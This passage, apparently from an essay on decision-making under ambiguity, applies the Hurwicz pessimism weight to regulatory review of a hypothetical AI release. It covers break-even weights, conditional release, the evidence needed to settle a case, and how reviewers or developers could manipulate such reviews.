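Bizet and Lévêque's *Ambiguity aversion and the expected cost of rare energy disasters* (2016) presented the expected cost of nuclear accidents as a function of α. Their best case, one large release of radioactive material per 10 million reactor-years, came from a manufacturer's safety analysis of a new reactor. Their worst case, one per 10,000, was based on the record of older reactors, which they used as a stand-in for public opinion. They put the cost at no more than €1.7 per megawatt-hour of electricity.

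Because the worst-case probabilities are 1,000 times the best-case ones, the cost is almost proportional to α, at about €0.5 per megawatt-hour for α = 0.3 and €1.2 for α = 0.7. If nuclear power were otherwise €1 per megawatt-hour cheaper than the alternative, the break-even α would be about 0.59. But when Bizet and Lévêque included the shock to the wider economy, the upper bound rose to €7. The choice of which harms to count therefore changed the cost more than moving α from 0.3 to 0.7 did.

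Other studies compare whole decision rules. Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni (2015), in *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report*, chose a limit on the century's carbon dioxide emissions using three rules: averaging over climate and economic models, using the most pessimistic model's expected payoff, and considering only the worst outcome in any model. The choice of rule changed the limit by 500 billion to almost 2,000 billion tonnes, equivalent to 0.25 to 1°C of warming. The choice of discount rate, which economists have debated far more, had an equally large effect.

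*Robustness Metrics*, by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, compares rankings under many rules, including Hurwicz's, for water supply in Adelaide, a regulated lake in Italy and flood protection on a hypothetical river modelled on the Rhine. The paper calls a ranking stable when different rules agree on it. A verdict that holds across a range of pessimism weights is stable in a narrower sense, because it may still change under a rule that also counts the estimates between the best and worst.

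In an example from *Newsvendor problem under complete uncertainty*, a study of decisions about new products, the Hurwicz rule recommends one option at α = 0.49 and a completely different one at α = 0.51. An analyst who reported only the result for 0.49 would not show readers that a tiny change in the weight changes the recommendation.

### Options in a contested case

With a 2% limit, the hypothetical release has a break-even weight inside the band, so the reviewers cannot simply announce a verdict. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible application, acknowledges the appeal of eliminating the worst case but warns of serious problems with it. Relying on the worst credible estimate here would also mean using a weight of 1, which the reviewers had already excluded from their band, while automatic approval would amount to the opposite extreme.

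Delay makes most sense when the release is irreversible and useful evidence is expected. Farber quotes White House guidance from 2003 that agencies should consider more research before making a rule if uncertainty significantly affects the conclusion. Farber also cites an estimate that early information about climate thresholds could be worth as much as 3% of gross world product. But delay postpones the system's benefits, and it is not a safe default if holding the system back is dangerous. If the review delays release without naming a test or setting an end date, it is in effect rejecting the system without having to justify that decision.

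Reviewers can attach conditions to a release that reduce the risk pessimists worry about while letting people start to benefit. Suppose that limiting access to vetted users would cut the highest credible estimate from 5% to 2.5%. The break-even weight would rise to 0.79, so the restricted release would pass at every weight in the band.

If the 2% limit came from weighing the release's benefits against a catastrophe, restrictions that also halve the benefits cut the limit to about 1%. The break-even weight then falls back to about 0.38, and the case is contested again. Restrictions help most when they reduce the danger much more than the benefit.

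Farber describes a technique, robust decision making, that could help find such conditions. Analysts using this technique, which was developed at the research organisation RAND, test a plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and identify the circumstances in which it fails. They then redesign the plan to deal with those failures and test it again. For an AI release, this might show that most of the bad cases involve one feature that the developer could withhold, such as the ability to act online without supervision.

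If neither evidence nor conditions can settle the case, the remaining disagreement is about values, and the reviewers can refer it to someone with the authority to make that judgement. A minister, for example, would only have to decide whether the worst credible estimate should get more than the break-even weight of 39%, which is easier than choosing an exact α. Referral is slower than deciding within the review and exposes the verdict to political pressure, so it suits a few important cases better than routine ones.

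### How much the highest estimate must fall

Rearranging the formula shows what evidence a developer would need in order to win approval. A release passes at a given α if

p_high ≤ p_low + (T − p_low)/α

The table gives the highest p_high that passes when p_low is 0.1%.

| Pessimism weight (α) | Under a 1% limit | Under a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 3.9% |
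| 0.3 | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 9.6% |

Under a 2% limit, lowering the highest credible estimate from 5% to 2.8% would make the contested release acceptable even at the most pessimistic weight in the band. Evidence that raised the estimate above 6.4% would lead everyone to reject the release. Either result would end the dispute without anyone changing their α. Under a 1% limit, everyone would approve only if the estimate fell to 1.4%. If it fell to just under 3.1%, the release would go from clearly rejected to contested.

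Because the low estimate has so little effect on the result, a developer should research whatever keeps the top estimate high. In similar work on climate policy, Drouet and colleagues identified the economic damage from warming as the most important source of disagreement among their models.

By Bayes' rule, a test result lowers the top estimate from 5% to about 2.8% if it is about 1.8 times as likely when the system is safe as when it would cause a catastrophe. Approval across the band under a 1% limit requires a ratio of about 3.7. The hypothetical safety test described earlier had a ratio of 9, so a pass would be enough in both cases.

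The people who hold the top estimate have to accept the ratio, which makes these requirements harder to meet than they look. Someone who suspects that a dangerous system would behave well during a test will think a pass proves little. Rosenberg and colleagues likewise expected even one of their best questions to bring opponents only slightly closer together.

Reviewers can use the same calculation to decide whether a test justifies a delay. If a safe system were only 1.2 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, a pass would lower the top estimate to 4.2% and raise the break-even weight under a 2% limit to 0.47, which is still inside the band of weights. A pass therefore could not settle the matter, though a fail might, so a developer hoping for approval should look for a more informative test.

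### What past decisions reveal

A regulator that has never published a weight still leaves evidence of one. Each approval implies that its α was no higher than the break-even for that case, and each rejection implies that its α was higher. Consider three hypothetical decisions:

| Credible range | Limit | Decision | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 2% | 0.5% | approved | α is at most 0.25 |
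| 0.1% to 3% | 0.5% | rejected | α is above 0.14 |
| 0.1% to 2% | 1% | rejected | α is above 0.47 |

The first two decisions place α between about 0.14 and 0.25. A regulator with that record should approve the hypothetical release under a 2% limit, where the break-even is 0.39, and a developer could reasonably complain if it did not. Under a 1% limit, the break-even of 0.18 falls within that range, so either verdict would be consistent with the record. If the regulator now adopted a band of 0.3 to 0.7, it would have to explain why its earlier approval required a weight below the entire band.

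No single α fits all three decisions. The regulator may have been inconsistent, but it may also have learned something, changed its policy after an election or privately used a different range. If it approved the first system because it didn't believe any estimate above 1%, the bound from that case rises from 0.25 to 0.49, and an α between 0.47 and 0.49 fits all three decisions. Some variation is also normal. Hope and colleagues note that one person's decisions often correspond to somewhat different weights in different situations.

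This exercise tests consistency, and a regulator can be consistently wrong. One that used α = 0.05 in every case would pass, and so would one that used 0.95. Past decisions may also reflect lobbying, haste or fear of blame, and fitting a weight to them makes those influences look like a principle.

A good safety record doesn't justify the weight either. If ten approved releases each carried an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, there would still be an 82% chance that none of them caused one. If the record did show that the true risks were low, that would be a reason to lower the range for future systems, but it still wouldn't show how cautious the regulator should be about what remains unknown.

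### Ways to manipulate the choice

The simplest way to manipulate the review is to choose the weights after seeing the estimates. Under a 2% limit, someone who wants to approve the hypothetical release can propose a band of 0.2 to 0.35, which sounds cautious enough but ends just below the break-even weight of 0.39. A dated public record of the band would show whether it was chosen after the estimates. Without such a record, a band that changes from case to case and always ends just below the break-even weight is a warning sign.

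Even when the band of weights is fixed, a reviewer can change the verdict by choosing which estimates to include in the range. A reviewer who dismisses every estimate above 2.8% can approve a release at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, and one who admits a single estimate of 10% can reject the same release at every weight in that band. McPhail and colleagues observe that selecting which scenarios to count already reflects a degree of risk aversion. Outsiders can detect the manoeuvre if the reviewers publish the excluded estimates and the break-even that would result from including them. A reviewer who honestly finds an argument too weak to support a 10% estimate for one company's model should also reject that argument for a rival's.

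Changing the scale is harder to notice. A probability of 0.1% is one in 1,000, and 5% is one in 20. Averaging 1,000 and 20 gives one in 510, or about 0.2%, which is within a 1% limit. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives 2.55%, which exceeds it. Both calculations use the same range and an α of 0.5, but only the second gives the weighted estimate that expected utility requires. Anyone who has the range and α can check the reported estimate by recalculating it.

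Ratios cause similar trouble in health policy, where the economist Brendon Andrews argues that regulators facing ambiguity may make mistakes if they see a treatment's cost-effectiveness ratio instead of its net benefit in money. Suppose a treatment costs $20,000 and adds between 0.1 and 1 year of healthy life, and a health service values a year at $50,000. The net benefit runs from −$15,000 to $30,000, which averages $7,500 at α = 0.5, so the treatment passes. The cost per year runs from $20,000 to $200,000, which averages $110,000, more than twice what the service would pay, so the treatment fails. An AI developer could cause the same kind of mistake by reporting risk per unit of economic benefit.

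Switching the baseline between total and added risk can also reverse a verdict, which gives people another way to steer the review. *Decision criteria under uncertainty and the climate problem* shows that even in a deliberately simple choice between trying to prevent global warming and doing nothing, the preferred policy depends heavily on the framing, as well as on the decision rule and the size of the costs. Reviewers can guard against this by naming the baseline before they see the estimates and publishing the break-even under both framings. If the two verdicts differ, they should treat the case as contested.

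A developer could also split the hypothetical release into five stages that each carry a fifth of the risk. Each stage would then have a range of 0.02% to 1% and pass a 1% limit at every α. Together the stages would carry about the same risk as the original release, which fails at every α above 0.18. A reviewer can catch this by keeping a running total of each system's risk and comparing that total with the limit.
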